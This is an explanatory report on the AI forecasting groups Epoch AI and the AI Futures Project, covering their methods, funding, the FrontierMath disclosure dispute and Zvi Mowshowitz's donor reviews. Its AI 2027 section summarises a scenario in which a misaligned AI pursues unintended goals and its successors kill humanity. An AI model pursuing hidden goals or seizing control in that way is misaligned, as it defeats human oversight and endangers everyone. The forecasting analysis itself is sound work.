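# Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and Zvi Mowshowitz's assessments of them

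## How does Mowshowitz review nonprofits, and where do these two appear?

Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project are research organisations that study how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Epoch AI collects data on how much computing power companies use to train their systems, what that costs, and what the finished systems can do. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts with dates. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario of the next few years published in April 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has assessed both organisations. His opinion matters beyond his readership because he has three times helped decide where a large funder of AI safety work sends its money, and he publishes a guide for other donors.

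### People and terms

Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which is mostly about AI, and anonymous donors pay him to do so full time. He also runs Balsa Research, a small policy group that wants Congress to repeal the Jones Act, a US shipping law. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him to listeners as a "superhuman information-absorbing-and-processing machine".

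Jaime Sevilla directs Epoch AI, whose datasets and trend estimates other forecasters use. Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project with Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of AI 2027. Kokotajlo says he left a philosophy PhD to work at AI Impacts, then the Center on Long-Term Risk, then OpenAI. He quit OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Besides scenarios, the AI Futures Project is developing policy recommendations and tabletop exercises, according to its page on the donation site Every.org. In a tabletop exercise, participants play governments, companies and AIs in a simulation of unfolding events.

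An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some named level of ability. People tend to quote a timeline as a single year, but careful forecasters spread probability over many years, so it matters which year is quoted. The median is the date with half the probability on each side, and the mode is the most likely date. For example, a forecaster might give 5% to the years before 2028, 20% to 2028, 14% to 2029, 10% to 2030, 7% to 2031, and spread the remaining 44% thinly over the decades after that. The mode is 2028, but the median is 2031 because the running total reaches only 49% by the end of 2030. Two people could therefore report different years for the same forecast.

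Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends on how many chips a company runs, how fast they are and for how long, so outsiders can sometimes estimate it even when the company publishes nothing. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Two forecasters can agree on timelines, for example that AI research will be automated by 2032, and still disagree about whether takeoff will last months or decades.

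### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund turns opinions into grants

Mowshowitz came to review nonprofits through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants with money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn set up the fund largely to take donation decisions out of his own hands, so that he could honestly tell people there was no point in lobbying him. The decisions went to recommenders, who assess the applicants in a round. Mowshowitz was one in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

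The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that each recommender specifies a marginal utility function for each application, which is a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars the group has already received. The simplest curve needs two numbers, the value of the first dollar and the amount at which a further dollar adds nothing. Recommenders then discuss the applications and adjust their curves. Tallinn draws curves too, but his describe how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software hands out the money in small instalments. Each instalment goes to the recommender with the highest current value on Tallinn's curves, and then to the application with the highest current value on that recommender's curves.

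For example, a hypothetical recommender has $500,000 to direct. She values the first dollar to group A at 1 and thinks A can use at most $500,000. She values the first dollar to group B at 0.5 and thinks B can use up to $1 million. For each group, the value of the next dollar falls linearly to zero at that limit. The first $250,000 goes to A, because until then A's next dollar is worth more than B's first. The software then gives B four dollars for every one it gives A, until the money runs out with A at $300,000 and B at $200,000. At that point the next dollar is worth 0.4 to either group. Doubling the value she places on every dollar would not change the result, because only the ratios matter.

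Under this design, one enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges this and warns that the grants do not represent the group's average opinion. The "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated extra recommender that averages everyone's curves with equal weight, partly offsets this. It allocated about a tenth of the money in each of the last two rounds Mowshowitz took part in. Tallinn can also adjust the final figures and make grants that the process did not endorse.

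Both of those rounds had twelve recommenders, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Fairness and Freedom tracks. Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track both times. An organisation's grant is the sum of its recommended amounts from the three tracks and the synthetic mean. Some of the money arrives early as a "speculation grant", which the fund later deducts from the total. In 2025 the fund added matching pledges, which it pays only when other donors contribute, and it gave a boost in the calculation to applicants who agreed to take part of their money in that form.

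The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $19.01 million in funding in its 2024 round. In 2025 it recommended $34.33 million, well above the planned $10–20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three people whose curves guided the funding, had expected to direct $2–4 million that year and directed $13.99 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorted the 89 recommended organisations by what they work on, put AI's share of the round at about 86%. The fund opened another round for 2026, with a main-track budget of $10–20 million and an announcement planned for September.

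### The Big Nonprofits Post

In 2021 Mowshowitz struggled to find applications worth funding, and he wrote mainly about the process. By 2024 the number of applications had more than doubled, their quality had improved, and nearly every applicant wanted to expand. *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024) therefore focuses on the organisations themselves, for readers who want to give money but don't know where. The 2025 edition, published that November, combines his findings from both rounds and adds some groups that applied to neither. There seems to be no 2026 edition as of early December 2026, but one may still follow, since the 2025 edition came out late in the year.

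Mowshowitz sorts the groups by type of work and gives each a confidence level rather than a rank. High means he knows enough to be confident the group is at least a good pick. Medium and low mean he is less sure and the donor should do more checking. Even low is, in his words, "high praise", since most of the 2024 applicants did not make the guide.

Mowshowitz presents these levels largely as a measure of his own information. He marks groups down somewhat if he last looked at them in 2024 and has heard nothing since, and says that low confidence often just reflects a lack of time. But the levels also reflect his view of a group's prospects, which more research might not change. Between the two editions he lowered the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, from medium to low, partly because he questioned whether its policy requests were too timid and whether Britain could influence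 anyone else. High ratings are fairly common. Eight of the twelve groups in the 2025 category that contains the AI Futures Project have one.

Each entry also has a funding band. Low means less than about $250,000 would probably meet the group's needs, medium means between $250,000 and about $2 million, and high means the group could make good use of more than $2 million. A reader commented on the 2025 edition that the label "Funding Needed" is misleading, because a tiny group about to close for lack of $100,000 would count as "low". The objection seems right, since the bands measure how much money a group could use, not how urgently it needs it. The bands also go out of date, as Mowshowitz warns. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, needed "None Whatsoever" in 2024 and was in the high band a year later.

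In choosing which groups to include, Mowshowitz mainly looked for those that help ensure AI does not kill everyone. He put the highest value on groups that influence the policies of governments and AI companies, and he also favoured technical research outside the mainstream, including the mathematical work known as agent foundations. He gave low priority to training programmes and organisations that support other organisations, because he thought plenty of direct work needed money and other recommenders would probably fund the rest. By 2025 he saw a counterargument, which was that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have a lot of money to donate, making it more useful to have more places to give it.

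Mowshowitz tells donors to use their own view of what works, even when it conflicts with his. He also tells them to look for projects they know about and large funders don't, because the obvious opportunities that remain unfunded are often ones that others considered and rejected. He argues for retrospective funding as well, which matters for his view of Kokotajlo. It means rewarding people for good work they have already done, without making them prove themselves again every year.

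Mowshowitz includes strong warnings in the guide. He spent well over the required hours on the 2024 round but still didn't have time to investigate every promising applicant seriously, so "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable". He repeats this for 2025. Readers should assume, he says, that a group got less attention than it deserved unless he already knew it from elsewhere. He advises donors to do their own research before giving an amount that is large for them, but advises against it for small gifts, because a donor who insists on checking everything may end up giving nothing.

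### Where the two organisations appear

The AI Futures Project is in both editions, with high confidence each time. The 2024 edition at first listed it by mistake as "The Scenario Project", and Mowshowitz later corrected the name. He called it the most compelling of that year's applications among those where he had no conflict of interest. The fund's money followed, though not always from his track:

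| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $71,000 | $1,530,000 |
| Freedom Track (includes Mowshowitz) | $352,000 | $361,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 | $0 |
| Synthetic mean | $82,000 | $144,000 |
| Total recommended | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
| Mowshowitz's confidence | High | High |
| Funding needed, per Mowshowitz | Medium | None right now |

In 2024 the Freedom Track supplied 70% of the group's total, and only one organisation got more from that track, by $1,000. In 2025 the group received the largest recommendation in the fund's table, but three quarters of it came from the Main Track, and ten organisations got more from the Freedom Track. Three recommenders shared the Freedom Track, so the figures don't show how much of either sum was due to Mowshowitz, though they do indicate that by 2025 the group had strong support from other people.

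"None right now" thus refers to the group's finances. Mowshowitz says that private donations and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant had left it comfortably funded for the medium term. SFF's own estimates are consistent with this. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* estimates that the group would have received $20,000 of an additional $5 million and $220,000 of an additional $15 million. That is at most 1.5% of the extra money, compared with 6% of the actual round. However, $500,000 of the 2025 grant was a matching pledge, so outside donors had to give before the group could collect all of it. They may already have done so by the time he wrote.

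Epoch AI has no entry in either edition of the guide, and it is not in SFF's tables for 2024 or 2025. Those tables list only recommended grants, so they don't show whether Epoch applied. If it didn't apply in 2024, that could fully explain its absence from that year's guide, which drew almost entirely on SFF applicants. In 2025 Mowshowitz included organizations that hadn't applied to SFF, but he set a higher bar for new entries because the post was already very long.

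Mowshowitz gives several possible reasons for leaving a group out. Some groups asked to be omitted, and he did not know about others or did not know them well enough. He also silently drops groups he considers a poor use of additional money even within their own field, and groups he expects his full opinion would not help. Only the last two reasons are unfavourable. He does not indicate in either edition which reason, if any, applies to Epoch, so his view of it has to come from his other posts. A general lack of interest in measurement is unlikely to be the reason, since he calls METR the "gold standard" for outside evaluations.

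## What does Epoch AI measure, and what does Sevilla expect?

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models because they thought the industry relied too much on hype, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Their 2022 paper on the growth of training compute was a success, and they founded an organisation to continue the work. Epoch launched with a team of seven and aimed to improve forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It is now an independent nonprofit that relies mainly on donations and does some paid work for AI companies, governments and investors.

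Sevilla is the co-founder and chief executive of Epoch AI, according to his staff page, *Jaime Sevilla*. In March 2026, Epoch AI's team page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, still listed him as executive director and Kokotajlo as a research advisor.

### Estimating training compute

Epoch's public database covers more than 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the two main ways Epoch estimates a model's training compute when the developer doesn't publish it.

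One way to estimate training compute is to count the operations. For most language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

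The other way starts from the hardware: number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × training time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, partly because chips have to wait for data.

Both methods work for the original transformer, the 2017 Google design that today's language models descend from. The larger version in Google's paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had 213 million parameters. It trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Google used eight Nvidia P100 chips for 3.5 days and put each chip's speed at 9.5 trillion operations per second. At 40% utilisation, that gives 9.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

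The two results differ by less than 5%, but this is partly luck. Google didn't publish the utilisation, and assuming 30% or 50% would have given 6.9 or 11.5 × 10^18. The factor of six also overstates the total, because about 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables, which need little arithmetic. Epoch's more careful layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. All these estimates are within a factor of two.

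Estimates for recent models can be much less accurate, because companies publish less. Epoch labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, 90% of the time. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. For some models Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores instead. It warns researchers to leave those entries out when they study how compute affects scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

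These errors matter less for long-run trends because the growth is so large. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Sevilla and co-authors, found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, roughly 50 million times as much as the original transformer.

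### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Compute is an input, so Epoch also tracks what models can do. A single benchmark is only useful for a while, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which lets Epoch compare two models even if they were never tested on the same one.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

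1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. Models rate highly if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks rate as hard if capable models do badly on them. To fix the scale, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

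For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on the first and 72% on the second. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

These are some of the record scores, as given by Epoch AI and, for the last one, by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*:

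| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Since September 2024, the record score has risen by about 14 points per year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before answering. At 14 points per year, the best model's expected score on a benchmark like ARC-AGI would rise from 20% to 80% in about a year.

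Fable 5.2 is above even this faster trend. Adding 14 points per year to Fable 5's score would have given about 168 by November. One possible explanation is that AI is now speeding up AI research, as the AI Futures Project predicted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposed using it to detect such an acceleration. But Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is "just one data point".

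People also dispute what the earlier acceleration means. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The post also suggests that people choose benchmarks based on what current models can do. If so, the acceleration could be an artefact, even though METR's separate measure, the time horizon, shows one too. An ECI point does have a definite meaning, since on any given benchmark it multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, but it covers only the kinds of task that people make into benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration, mostly in programming and mathematics, but similarly warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to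 check.

### Estimating a data centre from satellite images

Epoch also estimates how much computing power companies have, even when the companies reveal little. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the buildings. The type, size and number of units indicate how much heat the buildings can get rid of, and therefore how much power the computers inside can use. They excluded one of the site's three zones because it had so few units that they thought it unlikely to hold powerful AI chips.

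Four finished buildings remained, with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three showed signs of operating, such as coloured smears in the images where cooling fans were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at 170 megawatts, after allowing for racks that are probably empty. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming a four-month delay for installation, to calculate that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 76% of the work of an Nvidia H100, the usual unit of comparison, so the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s.

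The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. It is much more certain that Horinger is far behind the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch's trends page gives Colossus 2 a higher figure, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would put Horinger at about 5%. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity, using the lower figure for Colossus 2.

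### Sevilla's timeline and his colleagues'

On their podcast in September 2025, Sevilla gave 2034 as the most likely year for AI that can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as a human. Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and trends, said 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the order of the turns suggests who gave which answer. Sevilla gave no median, but it is probably later than 2034, since there is much more room for delay after that year than for surprises before it.

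Sevilla called his method "very crude". He expected the largest training run of 2030 to use about a thousand times as much compute as the largest runs of 2025. For comparison, GPT-4 used roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. He thought the resulting model would write nearly all code and solve open problems in mathematics and physics. Some tasks, perhaps including fine motor control and keeping track of a strategic situation, would take longer. He guessed these might need up to another hundredfold increase in compute, which could arrive by 2034.

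He also expected AI to raise economic growth from about 2% per year to 4% by the end of the decade, and to 10% once it could do all cognitive work. He thought much faster growth would require robots, because only about 30% of American working time is spent on tasks that people could do entirely remotely.

One of these predictions has already come true. Sevilla thought that by 2030 AI would do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, though perhaps not the Riemann hypothesis. Edelman said she wouldn't be surprised if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. A proof produced with AI arrived 14 months later, in November 2026. This suggests they were too cautious about mathematics. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the forecast, since both expected mathematics to be one of the easier fields for AI.

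Other people at Epoch had very different timelines. In another podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both researchers there, compared their median estimates for when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett said 10 to 15. The episode came out on 28 March 2025, according to *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away*, so their medians fall around 2060 and between 2035 and 2040. Both have since left Epoch to start a company, Mechanize.

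Erdil didn't dispute Epoch's data, but he thought that the most visible progress was in abilities the economy doesn't pay much for. Few people earn a living from proving theorems, and automating mathematics would remove only one of perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks in science. Most jobs depend on skills that nearly everyone has, such as adapting a plan when circumstances change. Erdil argued that evolution has probably optimised these skills, which would make them harder for AI to match. Chess ability, by contrast, varies enormously between people, and computers needed roughly 100,000 times more effective computing power to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion.

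Erdil saw no clear trend to extrapolate for everyday competence. He gave the example of Claude taking about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. That evidence is now out of date, since AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But software results are fairly easy to check, so his argument could still hold for much other work.

Erdil's own timelines have shortened. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, his median estimate for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, while Kokotajlo's was four. On the podcast, he said about 30 years for a similar milestone. He gave most weight to AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he expected.

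### From trends to economic change

Epoch's data can show how fast something has grown and whether the pace has changed. Using the data to predict when the economy will change requires several more assumptions.

The first is that growth in compute continues. Edelman said in September 2025 that growth had probably fallen below five times per year. Part of the past growth came from longer training runs, and companies don't want to wait much longer for a finished model. Without that contribution, she expected compute to grow 2.5 to 3 times per year. Epoch still reports a fivefold rate, but that is an average since 2020, so it would be slow to reflect a recent slowdown. Sevilla and Edelman expected 10^29 FLOP by 2030. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, compute would reach that level in late 2028 if it grew fivefold per year, and in spring 2031 if it grew 2.5 times per year.

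Supply could eventually slow growth too. The leading companies' computing capacity has been growing faster than the world's total because they have been taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* warns that this may end within a few years, after which their capacity could grow only about as fast as total production.

It's also unclear how benchmark scores translate into useful work. Epoch AI reviewed benchmarks of economically valuable tasks in February 2026 and judged them too self-contained to indicate full automation. Even full automation might not raise economic growth as much as expected. Barnett, who had the shorter timeline of the two, was only 70–80% sure that AI as good as humans at everything would push growth above 30% per year.

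### FrontierMath and Epoch's independence

Forecasters who disagree about all this can still use the same data, as long as they trust the people who collect it. Epoch damaged that trust with FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. It announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose until 20 December that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI announced its o3 model and a record score on FrontierMath the same day.

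In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, another of Epoch's founders, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

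Besiroglu and Sevilla published a fuller clarification on 23 January. According to Epoch AI's summary on Sevilla's page, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has access to the questions and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50. The complaint about disclosure seems justified to me, and Epoch largely conceded it. The access is a separate problem, because outsiders can't verify a verbal promise. The holdout set helps, since a model that did much better on the other 250 problems would look suspicious.

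Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists two further FrontierMath contracts with OpenAI in 2026, one of them for an audit of the data, as well as past or current work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Epoch says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and that it takes no position on AI policy or on whether AI progress is good. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, which gives it a financial interest in the industry it measures. It says it chose these stocks because they would pay off in the scenarios where its work matters most.

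Most of Epoch's donations come from Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In October 2026 it gave $22.7 million, by far its largest grant to Epoch. That brings its total since 2022 to $47.8 million, about 96% of the donations for which Epoch lists an amount. Jaan Tallinn gave $600,000 in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had recommended nothing for Epoch in its 2024 and 2025 rounds, gave $195,000 in May 2026 and $451,000 in October.

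## How does the AI Futures Project forecast, and how have its dates moved?

The AI Futures Project uses trends like the ones Epoch measures to forecast when AI will reach particular milestones and what will happen then. It writes scenarios that describe events month by month and builds models that give a probability for each date. Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjust the models' results using their own judgement and publish the adjusted forecasts too.

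### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its coding agents make its research about 50% faster. By March 2027 it has an AI that codes better than any human and is running many thousands of copies of it. By September the copies have helped build an AI that is better at research than anyone at the company, and the human staff struggle to keep up. China has stolen an earlier model, so OpenBrain is afraid to slow down.

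The story splits when staff find evidence that the newest AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and its successors kill humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain returns to a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, then builds a superintelligence that does what it is told. That leaves a few people with enormous power. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander describes them as a double-digit number of technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

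AI 2027 presents both of its endings as predictions, not recommendations. Its authors didn't think an intelligence explosion in 2027 was more likely than not. Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for it moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still the single most likely year in his forecast and because it "would be annoying to change".

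Writing a scenario one likely step at a time also favours early dates. A step that will most likely take three months could easily take a year, but it can't finish more than three months early. Adding up the most likely length of each step therefore tends to give too short a total.

### What time horizons measure

The team's models have relied heavily on time horizons, which METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each AI model they fitted a curve of this form:

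chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^slope)

An AI's 50% horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are shorter. For example, with a slope of 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of 6.75 hours.

At first METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

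If full automation of coding needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, getting there from 27 hours takes about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is 22 months, or September 2028. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it takes about 17 months, or April 2028. If full automation instead needs an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours and the slope is 1, it takes two more doublings, for a total of about 30 months at a steady 3.6 months each.

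Measurement errors have a fairly small effect on these dates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that plausible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or four months.

Whether 2,000 hours is the right target matters more. The AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. An AC has to handle the whole job, including vague requests, huge codebases and work that can't be checked automatically, while a horizon only describes performance on a particular set of tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) explains that a horizon isn't the length of time an AI can work alone,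 since AIs usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The lengths of METR's longest tasks are also the least certain. In the January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

Time horizon estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a far larger gap for real work. He uses benchmark scores to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That is 133 times the figure he derives from OpenAI's internal data, which implies an 80% horizon of about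 12 minutes on that data.

### Criticism of the original model

The team published a timelines model with AI 2027. It forecast a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than AC, in two ways. One method extrapolated time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then how much longer it would need to do real work at an AI company. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland's medians from the two methods are 2027 and 2028.

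In a long 2025 critique, the blogger titotal challenged the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon might take 10% less time than the last. Under that assumption, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, whether it starts at 27 hours or 27 seconds. The assumption therefore largely determines the answer, and titotal argued that the team hadn't justified it and that the curve fitted past data badly. Titotal also questioned how much the team assumed AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, and complained that the team hadn't explained its final adjustments.

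The AI Futures Project defended the shape of the curve in its *AI Futures Model* (2025), arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the doublings are already getting shorter, or by how much. The team did lower its estimate of early speed-ups from AI, before full automation, in a new model published in December 2025. This was a large part of why the model's dates for automated coding moved three to five years later.

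Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, which co-authored the original timelines work, also expected a longer wait, with median dates for a superhuman coder in the early 2030s. The team published these forecasts next to its own. Lifland had moved his personal median to 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model, and later wrote that he was glad he had.

### The model of December 2025

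The new model simulates progress at a leading AI company thousands of times with different assumptions. It starts with the automation of coding. The team extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons and guesses what horizon an automated coder (AC) would need. The team also allows for AI speeding up research, for each doubling of the horizon getting easier, and for compute and staff growing more slowly as companies run short of chips, money or energy.

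Once AI does all the coding, progress depends more on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding then helps less because the company still has limited compute for experiments. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human researcher's, and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.

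After that, AI improves itself. Better AI has better taste, so it gets more out of each experiment, but new ideas also become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before, even with no extra compute, and superintelligence can follow within months. Otherwise the intelligence explosion fizzles until the company gets more chips. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a milestone on the way to superintelligence, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

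The time horizons and past growth in compute are measurements, as is the Epoch data on AI companies' revenue that the team uses as a cross-check. The horizon an AC would need, the rate at which doublings get easier and how quickly research taste improves are guesses. The later stages therefore have much less evidence behind them than the first, and Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines.

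With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because of possible errors in the model and shortages of training data. He gave a 10% chance of AC by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2085. He put the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years.

### How the forecasts changed

These are the two men's medians, except where the table gives a probability:

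| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 (mode 2027) | – |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| August 2026 | SAR | 50% before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |
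| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) | 35–65% before 2028 (whole team) |

After the team's forecasts lengthened in 2025, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent mistakenly compared its new medians with 2027, which had been a mode (the single most likely year). In January 2026 the team published a correction, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, and pointed out that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027. The forecasts had lengthened, but the comparison overstated the change in Kokotajlo's by about a year.

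By April 2026 both men had moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth on METR's revised tasks and new models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, that continued the trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. That last change is based on judgement rather than measurement, and with four-month doublings it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

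In August the team reduced its reliance on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (2 if it makes them twice as fast). The simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate.

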